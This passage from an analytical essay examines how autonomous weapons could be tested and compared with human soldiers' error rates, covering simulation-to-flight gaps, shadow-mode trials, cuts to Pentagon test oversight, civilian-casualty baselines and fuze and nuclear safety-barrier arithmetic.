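Savings of this size are realistic. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments, then corrected the statistics for this. They reported that this made evaluating an automated vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

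Sampling dangerous conditions more often helps only if the testers know which conditions are dangerous. If they haven't thought of smoke, they won't sample it more often and may accidentally sample it less. They might then run 20,000 engagements covering the dangers they did think of and report a precise error rate that leaves out the largest danger.

The weights also come from the assumed operational profile. If the enemy lights fires in the streets and buses in smoke make up one scene in 100, the error rate rises to one in 10,000. The method has an advantage here because analysts can apply new weights to the old runs and get the new figure in minutes, but they first have to learn about the fires.

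Faster sampling does not reduce the mismatch between simulation and reality. If smoke affects the real seeker more than the simulated one, the estimated failure rate will be wrong, even if the programme obtains it 5,000 times faster.

### Trials without firing

In a captive-carry trial, an aircraft carries the weapon in flight without releasing it. The seeker scans real terrain in real weather, and testers record what the weapon would have attacked. The trial uses up no missiles or targets, and one flight can expose the seeker to hundreds of vehicles and buildings.

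Non-firing trials are an excellent way to discover that a weapon performs badly. Suppose testers fly 50 sorties and the seeker classifies 600 objects on each, for 30,000 in all. If it wrongly marks one harmless object in 500 as a target, the testers will see about 60 errors without anyone being hurt.

Non-firing flights are a less powerful way to show that a weapon is good, because objects on the same flight share the same weather, light and terrain. With 600 objects per flight and a correlation of 0.1 between errors on a flight, the design effect is 1 + 599 × 0.1, or about 61. The 30,000 classifications count as about 490 independent ones, so even if all are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is about one in 160. Testers should therefore fly in as many different places and conditions as they can, instead of collecting more objects on each flight.

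The result is also a rate per object. If the weapon examines 50 objects before each attack, an error rate of one in 10,000 objects means about one wrong attack in 200.

Captive trials also leave out the end of the engagement, because the seeker stays at the aircraft's speed and height instead of diving until the target fills its view. If the weapon makes its final choice in the last few seconds, live firings have to supply the evidence about those seconds.

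Software can also run in what engineers often call shadow mode, where human operators fly the drone and choose the targets while the software records what it would have attacked. A force could do this during a war and collect thousands of decisions in the conditions that matter most, without giving the software any control.

Reviewers then have to establish what each target was before they can count errors. They can't investigate every decision, so they are likely to concentrate on those where the operator and the software disagreed. Suppose the software makes 20 errors in 20,000 decisions, and the operators make the same mistake in ten of those cases. Reviewers who check only the disagreements will find the other ten errors and report half the true rate. A disagreement can also be impossible to settle, for example if the operator lets a van go that the software would have attacked and nobody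 learns who was inside.

In a silent trial, the drone also flies where the operator sends it. Once the software would have chosen a different route, the trial no longer shows what the software would have encountered. Silent trials therefore work best for single decisions, such as whether to fire at an object already in view, and worst for a weapon that searches an area for an hour.

While the software runs in shadow mode, the enemy adapts to the weapon as its human operators use it. Soldiers who have learned to hide from a person watching a thermal camera may not know what confuses the software, and they have no reason to find out until it starts attacking them. A clean record in shadow mode is therefore good evidence about the first days of autonomous use but weaker evidence about the following months.

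### Dogfighting in simulation and in flight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has one of the few public comparisons between combat AI in simulation and in the air. In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The agency's researchers then tested AI in a real aircraft, with a test pilot on board who could turn the AI off.

The program stopped performing as it had in the simulator. Josh Wallin, of the think tank CNAS, told a public audience that included a reporter from Air & Space Forces Magazine that many of the novel behaviours that had excited researchers in simulation led the pilots to shut the AI off. The mismatch he described arose because the simulation had left out the pilot, and may have had little to do with how well it modelled the aircraft. The manoeuvres might even have won the fight, but the pilots ended the trial before anyone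 could find out.

Simulated trials of an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop have the same gap. A watchful operator would prevent some of the predicted errors, so the real error rate could be lower. Operators might also stop a weapon that was behaving correctly, or get used to strange behaviour and fail to stop it when it was wrong. To estimate these effects, testers would have to put operators in the simulation, which would then run at human speed, like the F-35's.

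The researchers closed much of the gap. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the AI had flown dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, and that the safety pilots had not needed to switch it off in those fights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. The development succeeded, but it did not validate the simulator. Even if all 21 flights had matched the simulator, the upper bound on the mismatch rate would be 13%, and the engineers were changing the software during that period.

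### Fewer people to check the simulations

A weapon's makers, and often its future users, want its simulation accredited, so an independent office must be able to refuse. In December 2024 DOT&E refused to approve the Missile Defense Agency's test plan over a lack of resources for future flight tests. During the following year the agency received full funding to replace one major test ship and partial funding for a second, which DOT&E says resolves one of the main reasons for its refusal. Those ships should produce some of the live data needed to validate the agency's models.

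The May 2025 cuts make such refusals harder to prepare. Hegseth reduced DOT&E from 126 civilian posts to 30 when 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff took on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Those staff pointed in particular to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, Military Times reports. An official with no background in that field would struggle to judge whether a simulated jammer resembles a real one, which may be the most important thing to check for an autonomous weapon.

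The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell from 265 to 173 in one year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them. DOT&E decided oversight of others was no longer necessary, and those programmes can now use a simulation in operational tests without DOT&E's approval. Even with the shorter list, there are nearly six programmes for each of the 30 posts, compared with about two before.

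The Institute for Defense Analyses had also managed the Pentagon's raw test data under the contract that Hegseth ended. Drawing on GAO's audit, a letter to Hegseth on the website of the Office of Senator Warren (2026) says DOT&E staff went without that central store of data for roughly two months. The letter adds that by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 rapid-prototyping and rapid-fielding efforts were on the oversight list. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this faster route to avoid some operational testing.

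Hegseth's memo described the lost functions as redundant and not required by law, and GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. Oversight was already incomplete before the cuts. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E observed only five of the 22 missile-defence events, most of which took place before June, and one of the three with live interceptors.

The accreditation rules may also be easier to set aside now. In January 2026 the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not written into law, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The accreditation rules are department instructions and manuals, so the board could presumably waive many of them. Kane and Chaudhry support removing outdated barriers, but point out that NSPM-11 calls for reliable and controllable AI without naming an office responsible for assuring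 it.

Outsiders know from DOT&E's annual reports how few interceptors the Missile Defense Agency fires and that Patriot lacks an accredited model. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website. The watchdog group POGO found in mid-August that the files were still online for anyone who had the addresses, and it has posted its own copies. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded that Hegseth restore the reports. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. A published list of untested countermeasures could help an enemy choose one, but DOT&E already puts sensitive findings in classified reports, including those on missile defence.

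## Comparing error rates with those of human soldiers

If nobody can afford the trials needed to show that an autonomous weapon errs less than once in 10,000 engagements, its supporters can propose the easier standard that it shoot the wrong people less often than soldiers do. This could require far fewer trials, but estimates of human error rates vary widely, and two published figures for the same air campaign differ by a factor of 31.

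### The argument for a lower bar

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, set out the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thinks robots could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is clearer, when a frightened soldier might shoot first. It also doesn't get angry or want revenge. Arkin also mentions "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into a story they already believe, and expects that engineers can build robots without it.

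Arkin's evidence about people includes a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting someone without need. This figure is the share of people who admitted to at least one incident, so it can't be converted into a rate of mistaken attacks. Arkin later supported a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until they could meet his standard. He argued for what a weapon would have to achieve and didn't assume that any weapon had achieved it.

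Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, made a more practical case in July 2026, when he told a round table at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, that machines can outperform human operators in some instances (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). But a machine that fights better doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. For example, a program that wins more dogfights than a pilot may be no better at telling an airliner from a bomber.

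Deptula, the institute's dean and a retired Air Force general, goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that well-designed weapons under suitable controls will make the use of force more ethical, and that a ban would be counterproductive.

Ray Ramos replied from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People* (October 2026). He describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

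Ramos had air support, elite troops and several sources that agreed, and he was still wrong, so advocates of autonomous weapons could cite his case as a strong example of human error. He accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that AI computes and does not judge, and he objects to letting it make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

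Part of this is a prediction about error rates in cluttered places, which trials could test. Ramos may well be right about today's systems, but one firefight can't show how often a platoon leader would misread such a scene, or whether a machine would misread one more often.

### What the records of human error leave out

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, about 24% of US battle deaths. This is probably the most quoted figure on human error in combat, but it is a share of deaths, not an error rate. To calculate an error rate, analysts would need to know how many times American crews fired, or how many friendly vehicles they had in their sights but did not fire on, and nobody counted either.

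Friendly fire's share of deaths also depends on how well the enemy fights. Iraqi forces killed a little over 110 Americans. If they had killed ten times as many and American crews had made the same mistakes, friendly fire would have caused about 3% of the deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, noted in *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?* (1993) that the share looked high partly because total losses were so low. It also thought the 2% usually quoted for earlier wars was much too low, and the true share may have been 15% to 20%. Reporting had improved by 1991, partly because American tank rounds contained depleted uranium, which left traces on the vehicles they hit. Many of the 1991 cases also involved crews shooting at distant vehicles in poor visibility, a different task from that of a radar-hunting munition.

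Counts of civilian casualties also don't give an error rate for soldiers. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Trabucco and Heller use a similar figure in *Beyond the Ban* when comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers. The finding is useful because the makers of these weapons promise better identification. But it divides harmful incidents by cause, and leaves out the engagements in which soldiers identified people correctly. The share could be half whether soldiers misidentified people in one engagement in 50 or one in 5,000.

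Official counts also miss deaths that nobody reports to the military or that its staff can't confirm. The US-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths from roughly 35,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors reports of civilian deaths, estimates at least 8,000. Even a perfect count of deaths would not give the share of strikes that went wrong, since one bad strike can kill a hundred people. Most of these strikes were also planned or directed air strikes, where staff could watch video and consult a lawyer, which a soldier at a checkpoint can't do.

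Psychologists know the denominator in their experiments because they decide how many scenes each person sees. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues had people play a video game in which men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone, and players had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Players made more mistakes when the researchers cut the time limit from 850 milliseconds to 630. The human error rate therefore depends partly on the time limit the experimenter chooses, and a weapons maker who wanted a standard that was easy to beat could choose a shorter one. Half of the men in the game were armed, far more than on most streets, and the players were in no danger. The results have no reporting bias, but most of the players were students, and none had gone twenty hours without sleep in the field.

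Human error rates also change with training. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) reports that people who practised holding back automatic responses on a computer then shot fewer civilians in a simulation. A weapon that makes fewer errors than soldiers do now might not make fewer than the same soldiers would after better training.

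Strike investigations provide the most detail. Crootof describes a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in October 2015, and another in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. She attributes both partly to confirmation bias, because the operators took ambiguous information as evidence that their target was legitimate. That supports Arkin's point about scenario fulfilment. But investigators choose cases because something went visibly wrong, and the same bias may have been present in thousands of strikes that hit legitimate targets. The investigations can therefore help explain how people err, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

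### One strike in five, or one in 157

The best attempt to supply a denominator came from the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal in *The Uncounted*, which The New York Times Magazine published in November 2017. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, then tried to identify every strike in three areas that Islamic State had held, and found 103. They interviewed witnesses and survivors, examined bomb fragments and compared satellite images. About one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians.

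The coalition's own figures gave a much lower rate. It had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

These two rates have different numerators. Khan and Gopal counted a strike if their reporting on the ground showed that it had killed a civilian. The coalition counted a strike only if its staff had received an allegation or noticed a problem and had judged it credible, usually without visiting the site. Its count therefore left out deaths that nobody reported.

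The two rates also cover different strikes. The coalition's rate is for all of Iraq, including strikes on isolated positions in the desert, whereas Khan and Gopal chose three populated areas. That choice probably explains some of the 31-fold gap. Their rate is based on 103 strikes, so chance alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 28%. The true interval is probably wider because strikes in the same neighbourhood are not fully independent. Even 12% is 19 times the official rate.

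Neither rate measures unintended engagements, because both include deaths that commanders lawfully accepted. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found no discernible Islamic State target nearby, which suggests that roughly one strike in ten hit the wrong place. They lacked access to the classified intelligence behind each strike, so some of these strikes may have had a target they couldn't see.

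If a weapon makes no errors in testing, the zero-failure formula gives three very different values for the number of trials needed to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is lower than that of these strikes.

| Human baseline | Rate | Failure-free strikes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and Gopal, any civilian death | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| Khan and Gopal, no target found nearby | about 1 in 10 | 29 |
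| Coalition, acknowledged civilian deaths | 1 in 157 | 469 |

A programme could complete 14 strikes in a week and then truthfully claim to have beaten the human baseline, although the results would be consistent with a weapon that killed civilians in 19% of its strikes. A weapon that killed civilians in one strike in 50 would do so a tenth as often as people by the first baseline, but three times as often by the last.

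The same people also need to look for errors in both the human and the autonomous strikes. If the coalition's staff assessed the human strikes from their desks and journalists investigated the autonomous strikes on the ground, a weapon with the same error rate as humans could look many times worse. An armed force that tested its weapon on a range and took its human baseline from Khan and Gopal would bias the comparison in the weapon's favor, because a range has no civilians sheltering out of sight.

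### What it costs to measure the baseline

Beating people by any margin is a weak claim, so suppose a programme wants to show that its weapon halves the human error rate. Call the human rate *h* and the machine's rate *m*. If testers know *h* exactly, the number of machine engagements they need, at 95% one-sided confidence and 80% power, is about

*n* = [(1.645√*h* + 0.842√*m*) / (*h* − *m*)]²

If soldiers err once in 1,000 engagements and the weapon once in 2,000, a test to show that the weapon errs less often needs about 20,000 engagements. In that many engagements, soldiers would average 20 errors and the weapon ten, and the weapon passes if it makes 12 or fewer. RAND's simpler formula for cars would give about 12,400, which is too low for a difference this large.

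If nobody knows the human rate, testers have to measure it too, and luck can then affect both counts. Each side needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*h* + *m*) / (*h* − *m*)²

engagements, or 37,000 for the same two rates. The total is 74,000, nearly four times as many as before, and soldiers have to carry out half of them. An existing record of soldiers' engagements could replace many of those, and a very large record would bring the machine's number back down towards 20,000. It would have to be a record that included the uneventful engagements.

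Both numbers grow in proportion as errors become rarer, so the comparison needs few engagements only where people often make errors. For a human rate of one in 10,000, the programme needs about 200,000 machine engagements if that rate is already known, or 370,000 each for machines and humans if it is not. If the known baseline is Khan and Gopal's one in five, about 85 strikes would be enough to show that a machine halved it. With the coalition's one in 157, it would take about 3,100.

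If testers assume a human error rate instead of measuring it, they may judge a weapon safer than the soldiers it replaces when it errs more often. Suppose they assume that soldiers err once in 1,000 engagements and the true rate is one in 5,000. A weapon that errs once in 2,000 would probably pass as having halved human error, though it errs two and a half times as often as the soldiers.

### Giving both sides the same task

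Even accurate counts can mislead if soldiers are given the harder missions. The invented figures below are for a weapon that is twice as dangerous as soldiers in every setting.

| | Error rate in open desert | Error rate in towns | Share of engagements in the desert | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 95% | about 1 in 510 |
| Soldiers | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 30% | about 1 in 140 |

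The weapon's overall error rate looks nearly four times better than the soldiers' because commanders mostly send it to the desert. This is quite likely in practice, since a sensible commander would use a new weapon where mistakes are least likely.

Testers can avoid the problem by showing the machine and the human operators the same recorded scenes. This also reduces the number of scenes needed, because testers learn nothing about which is better from a scene that both get wrong. If half of the machine's errors occur in scenes that people also misjudge, the number needed falls from 37,000 to about 25,000. At one minute per scene, 20 operators could judge that many in about 21 hours each. Differences between operators would weaken the result somewhat, but armed forces could clearly afford to measure the human baseline for recognizing targets. They have published surprisingly little work of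 this kind.

One of the few public comparisons involves Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for finding targets in images and other data. Air Force Times, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report, reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, which means it erred about two and a half times as often. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy. They also don't separate overlooking a tank from mistaking a bus for one, although only the second error is likely to kill the bus's passengers.

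Recorded scenes can't reproduce fear, exhaustion or the knowledge that someone will die. Tests that use them will understate human error rates if those conditions make soldiers perform worse, as Arkin believes, and overstate them if danger makes soldiers more careful about doubtful targets. Soldiers and machines should also have as long to decide in the test as they would in combat. A missile defence crew may have seconds, but a team watching a house may have all day, so a machine's speed is much less useful to the team.

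A fair comparison also requires the enemy to be trying equally hard to fool the soldiers and the software. Camouflage in Ukraine developed against human drone pilots, but it works on software as well. In an Air Force Times article on Ukrainian drones, Matviyuk says automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". Error rates that are equal before the enemy has adapted to the software may not stay equal.

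Soldiers rarely work unaided now, so an autonomous weapon should be compared with soldiers who have machine assistance. Suppose unaided soldiers err once in 500 engagements and a machine errs once in 1,000. If the same machine only recommends targets, and operators catch 60% of its mistakes without adding their own, the pair errs once in 2,500. Ramos wants this arrangement, and a weapon that errs less often than unaided soldiers may still err more often than the pair.

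The benefit depends on operators catching mistakes. If they catch only 10%, the operator and machine together err about once in 1,100, which is hardly better than the machine alone. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The tests therefore need to include people approving targets at a wartime pace.

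Past cases are hard to sort into human and machine errors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof blames automation bias, because the ship's Aegis combat system displayed the airliner as a fighter jet icon and the crew deferred to it despite contrary data. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. An analyst could reasonably include those 290 deaths in the human baseline or leave them out.

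### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Of those pupils, 73 were boys, though early reports called it a girls' school. UN investigators counted 157 dead, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

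The basic cause of the strike is fairly well established. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings from the military's own investigation that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used that listing without checking it against current images. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine cites reports that an analyst had raised concerns as early as 2019, but that the site still passed later reviews as a valid target.

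AI's contribution is less clear. The people who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans. But according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished report lists overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence and old images. The two accounts may be compatible, since relying too much on a tool is a human mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) suggests that AI may have amplified the faulty intelligence without creating it. Hegseth's advisers said the report would not be released until after the elections on 3 November, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published it since.

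The strike is therefore weak evidence for either side of the comparison. It doesn't show that people identify targets badly by eye, because the people who approved it were apparently working from a wrong record. It also doesn't show whether an autonomous weapon would have done better or worse. A weapon that flew to the listed coordinates and attacked would have hit the school too, but one that examined the building first might have detected the sports field painted on the asphalt and broken off, if its makers had trained it to do so.

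A comparison can leave out a large source of error if testers give both sides perfect data. Suppose soldiers misidentify one target in 1,000 and a weapon halves that, but one target record in 500 is out of date and both the soldiers and the weapon trust the records. The total error rate falls from 3 per 1,000 to 2.5 per 1,000, an improvement of 17% instead of 50%. Showing an improvement that small would take about 70,000 engagements, even with a known baseline. Fixing the records would prevent four times as many errors as switching to the weapon. Some of that work may suit AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions an automated check against public services such as Google Maps, which could flag a suspicious site for a person to review.

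### Whether matching soldiers would be enough

The argument for accepting parity is that if a weapon kills fewer bystanders than soldiers would in the same attacks, a government that refuses to use it because it isn't perfect is choosing more deaths. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, takes a similar approach, drawing on recent US operations and focusing on how to prevent inadvertent engagements. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians and hold these weapons to the wrong standard. Many objections also assume that people in combat have understanding or compassion that machines lack. Heller (2023) challenges this assumption in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, and the record of human error is bad enough to make the challenge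 hard to dismiss.

Others would object to the weapon even if it made fewer errors than soldiers. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people, because he considers the human capacity to act critically important. Soldiers sometimes decide not to shoot an exhausted enemy they could lawfully shoot, and a count of mistaken attacks leaves out that restraint. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the moral question is about removing people from a role that was supposed to rest on their judgement. Trials can't settle these objections. A human baseline is useful only to people who reject them, and those people still have to find one.

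Accountability is a more practical difference. Ramos told his commander at once that the order to fire had been his decision and responsibility. The law is unsettled on who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). That could affect the error rate, since people who expect to answer for a mistake have a reason to take care and to report it.

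But often nobody is held accountable for soldiers' mistakes either. Crootof points out that nobody is criminally liable for an accident in war if nobody acted wilfully, and that neither international nor US law gives the victims a remedy. She wants a compensation system that covers errors by both people and machines. If states adopted one, the difference in accountability between soldiers and machines would shrink. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider their report credible.

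The number of attacks may matter more than either of these. A lower error rate per attack reduces the total number of errors only if the number of attacks doesn't rise enough to offset it. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US forces carried out 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, and Maven has since sped up targeting to as many as 5,000 targets in a day. At the coalition's old rate of one in 157, about 83 of 13,000 strikes would kill civilians. If a force struck 5,000 targets every day for 38 days at half that rate, about 605 strikes would kill civilians.

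That is an extreme case, and a force may run out of missiles or targets first. Supporters can also reply that more strikes might end a war sooner, or replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. Those arguments are reasonable, but they concern the whole campaign, so they need evidence about the whole campaign. *Crimes of Dispassion* raises the opposite concern, that making violence more systematic has tended to produce more of it, and says the speed and scale of AI-enabled weapons make this concern more pressing.

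Matching soldiers' error rate per attack also doesn't account for the risk that weapons with identical software fail together. A government that wanted the weapon to do no more harm than soldiers do would have to limit total harm over a campaign as well as the error rate per attack. Under that limit, a weapon that only matched soldiers' error rate could make no more attacks than they would have made, which would remove much of the reason for buying it.

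## Safety arguments from design, operating limits and monitoring after fielding

Armed forces already field weapons on claims far stricter than one catastrophic failure in 10,000. Sparrow and colleagues point out that systems containing explosives enter service once analyses have put the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, and that it is infeasible to test such low probabilities to statistical significance. If engineers can responsibly make such claims about artillery shells, a shortage of trials may not rule out a similar claim about an autonomous weapon, depending on how the engineers arrive at the figure.

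### How a fuze gets to one in a million

A fuze sets off a munition's warhead, and its safety mechanism must keep it from doing so while soldiers carry or load the munition. Redington (2024), a US Army fuze engineer, writes in *Proving Fuze Safety* that First World War fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism and that their warheads were prone to going off by accident. By the Second World War, a fuze had to sense two independent signs of launch before it armed. For example, one lock might open only under the acceleration of firing, and another only when the shell spins. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a jolt but doesn't spin, so the spin lock stays closed.

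The US fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, allows at most one fuze in a million to arm before launch, one in 10,000 before it leaves the launch tube, and one in 1,000 before it is a safe distance from the crew. An earlier revision, *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires engineers to calculate the failure rate and then verify it "to the extent practical by test and analysis", so a programme doesn't have to run three million trials to demonstrate the one-in-a-million rate.

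The calculation uses a fault tree, a diagram of everything that would have to go wrong. Where two independent failures must happen together, engineers multiply their probabilities. If each lock fails once in 1,000 times, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Testers can demonstrate one in 1,000 for each lock with 2,995 failure-free trials at 95% confidence, or about 6,000 trials for both.

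*The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited* (Gladstone, 2003) quotes the minutes of the 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons centre, where the one-in-a-million rule originated. The engineers wanted a reasonably good chance that nobody would die in firing the whole stockpile of an item, and they worked back from that limit on total harm to a failure rate. They calculated that two independent safety features could each fail once in 2,500 times and together still achieve a rate of one in five million (the exact product is one in 6.25 million).

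### Nuclear weapons and the Goldsboro accident

Nuclear weapon designers use the same method. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident, such as a crash or fire. If an accident sets off the weapon's conventional explosive at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

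No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, but that record can't establish a very low probability of detonation. Even 30 relevant accidents without a detonation would only support an upper limit of about 10% on the probability per accident. Weaver, an engineer at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a safety group there found in the late 1960s that too few weapons had been in accidents to draw any statistically significant conclusion. Designers now nest several safety subsystems inside one another and multiply their failure probabilities, which Weaver notes is valid only if the subsystems fail independently.

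Safety mechanisms can fail together in a single accident. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and the remaining one, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. If each mechanism had been assigned a failure rate of one in 1,000, multiplying the rates as though failures were independent would have put the chance of all four failing at one in a trillion.

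The arithmetic of shared causes is unforgiving. Take two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times, and let a tenth of those failures come from something that defeats both. The chance that both fail is then about

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

which is 100 times the claimed rate. If only one failure in 100 has a shared cause, the result is still about one in 91,000.

Testing the two barriers separately doesn't show how often they fail together. To show with 95% confidence that the second barrier fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases where the first fails, testers would have to see the first fail about 3,000 times and the second hold every time. If the first barrier fails once per 1,000 trials, that takes about three million trials, and multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates was supposed to avoid that much testing.

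Sandia's engineers avoided this problem by studying how parts fail. When they exposed components to fires and other accident conditions, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They then based designs on "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link is a switch that passes the arming signal only after it receives a complex pattern that is extremely unlikely to occur in nature. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, and it is made to fail at a lower temperature than the barriers around it. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before it gets hot enough to breach the barriers. The argument depends on melting points, which engineers can measure without staging every possible fire.

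Redington, drawing on 40 years' experience, says safety-critical systems keep failing through interactions nobody had imagined. In one of his examples, marking certified components "pass" caused them to fail.

### Whether target recognition splits into barriers

The locks in a fuze open in response to a simple physical event, the firing of the gun. A loitering munition has to distinguish missile launchers from other objects, and there is no known lock that opens only when the object is a missile launcher.

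According to Redington, the guidance from the Army's fuze reviewers is to put the failure probability of software at around 100%. A fuze that contains software can still pass if a physical barrier keeps the overall rate low enough. If reviewers treated target-recognition software the same way, they would assume that it always chose wrongly, and something else would have to keep wrong attacks below one in 10,000. This is a useful exercise because it forces a programme to name the other barriers, though the assumption is surely too harsh on software that has passed thousands of varied trials.

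One design option is to add a second sensor. Suppose a radar and a thermal camera each mistake a bus for a launcher once in 1,000 times, and the weapon attacks only if both report a launcher. If their errors were independent, the weapon would attack one bus in a million. But even the least similar image detectors in Nagao and Machida's simulator made errors with a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, the weapon would attack about one bus in 5,000, though the errors of a radar and a camera may be less correlated than those of two cameras.

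An enemy can make this much worse, because an enemy has a reason to look for whatever fools both sensors at once, whereas aircraft fires damage safety devices by chance. A metal box with a radar reflector on top and a stove inside might look like a launcher to both sensors, and soldiers could set one up beside a farmhouse. If such decoys appear in 1% of engagements and fool both sensors half the time, the weapon attacks the wrong place in one engagement in 200. Each sensor may still perform as it did in testing when no decoy is present.

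Human approval is a stronger safeguard if the operator has information from a source the weapon does not use. An operator who sees only the weapon's thermal image can make the same mistake as the software. A wrong entry in a target database can also mislead both, even if the operator reads the coordinates carefully.

Designers can make a weapon's safeguards more like a fuze's locks by basing them on facts that are hard to fake, such as a target's speed. Requiring an approach speed of 300 metres per second would stop a warship's weapon from firing on a fishing boat, but not necessarily on a jet. In 2003, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile.

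### Assurance cases

Evidence about an autonomous weapon can come from trials, physics, software analysis or crew training, and most of it can't be combined in a single multiplication. Engineers can combine it in an assurance case. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) describes an assurance case as a set of explicit, evidence-based arguments that people can trust a system enough to use it for a given purpose. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

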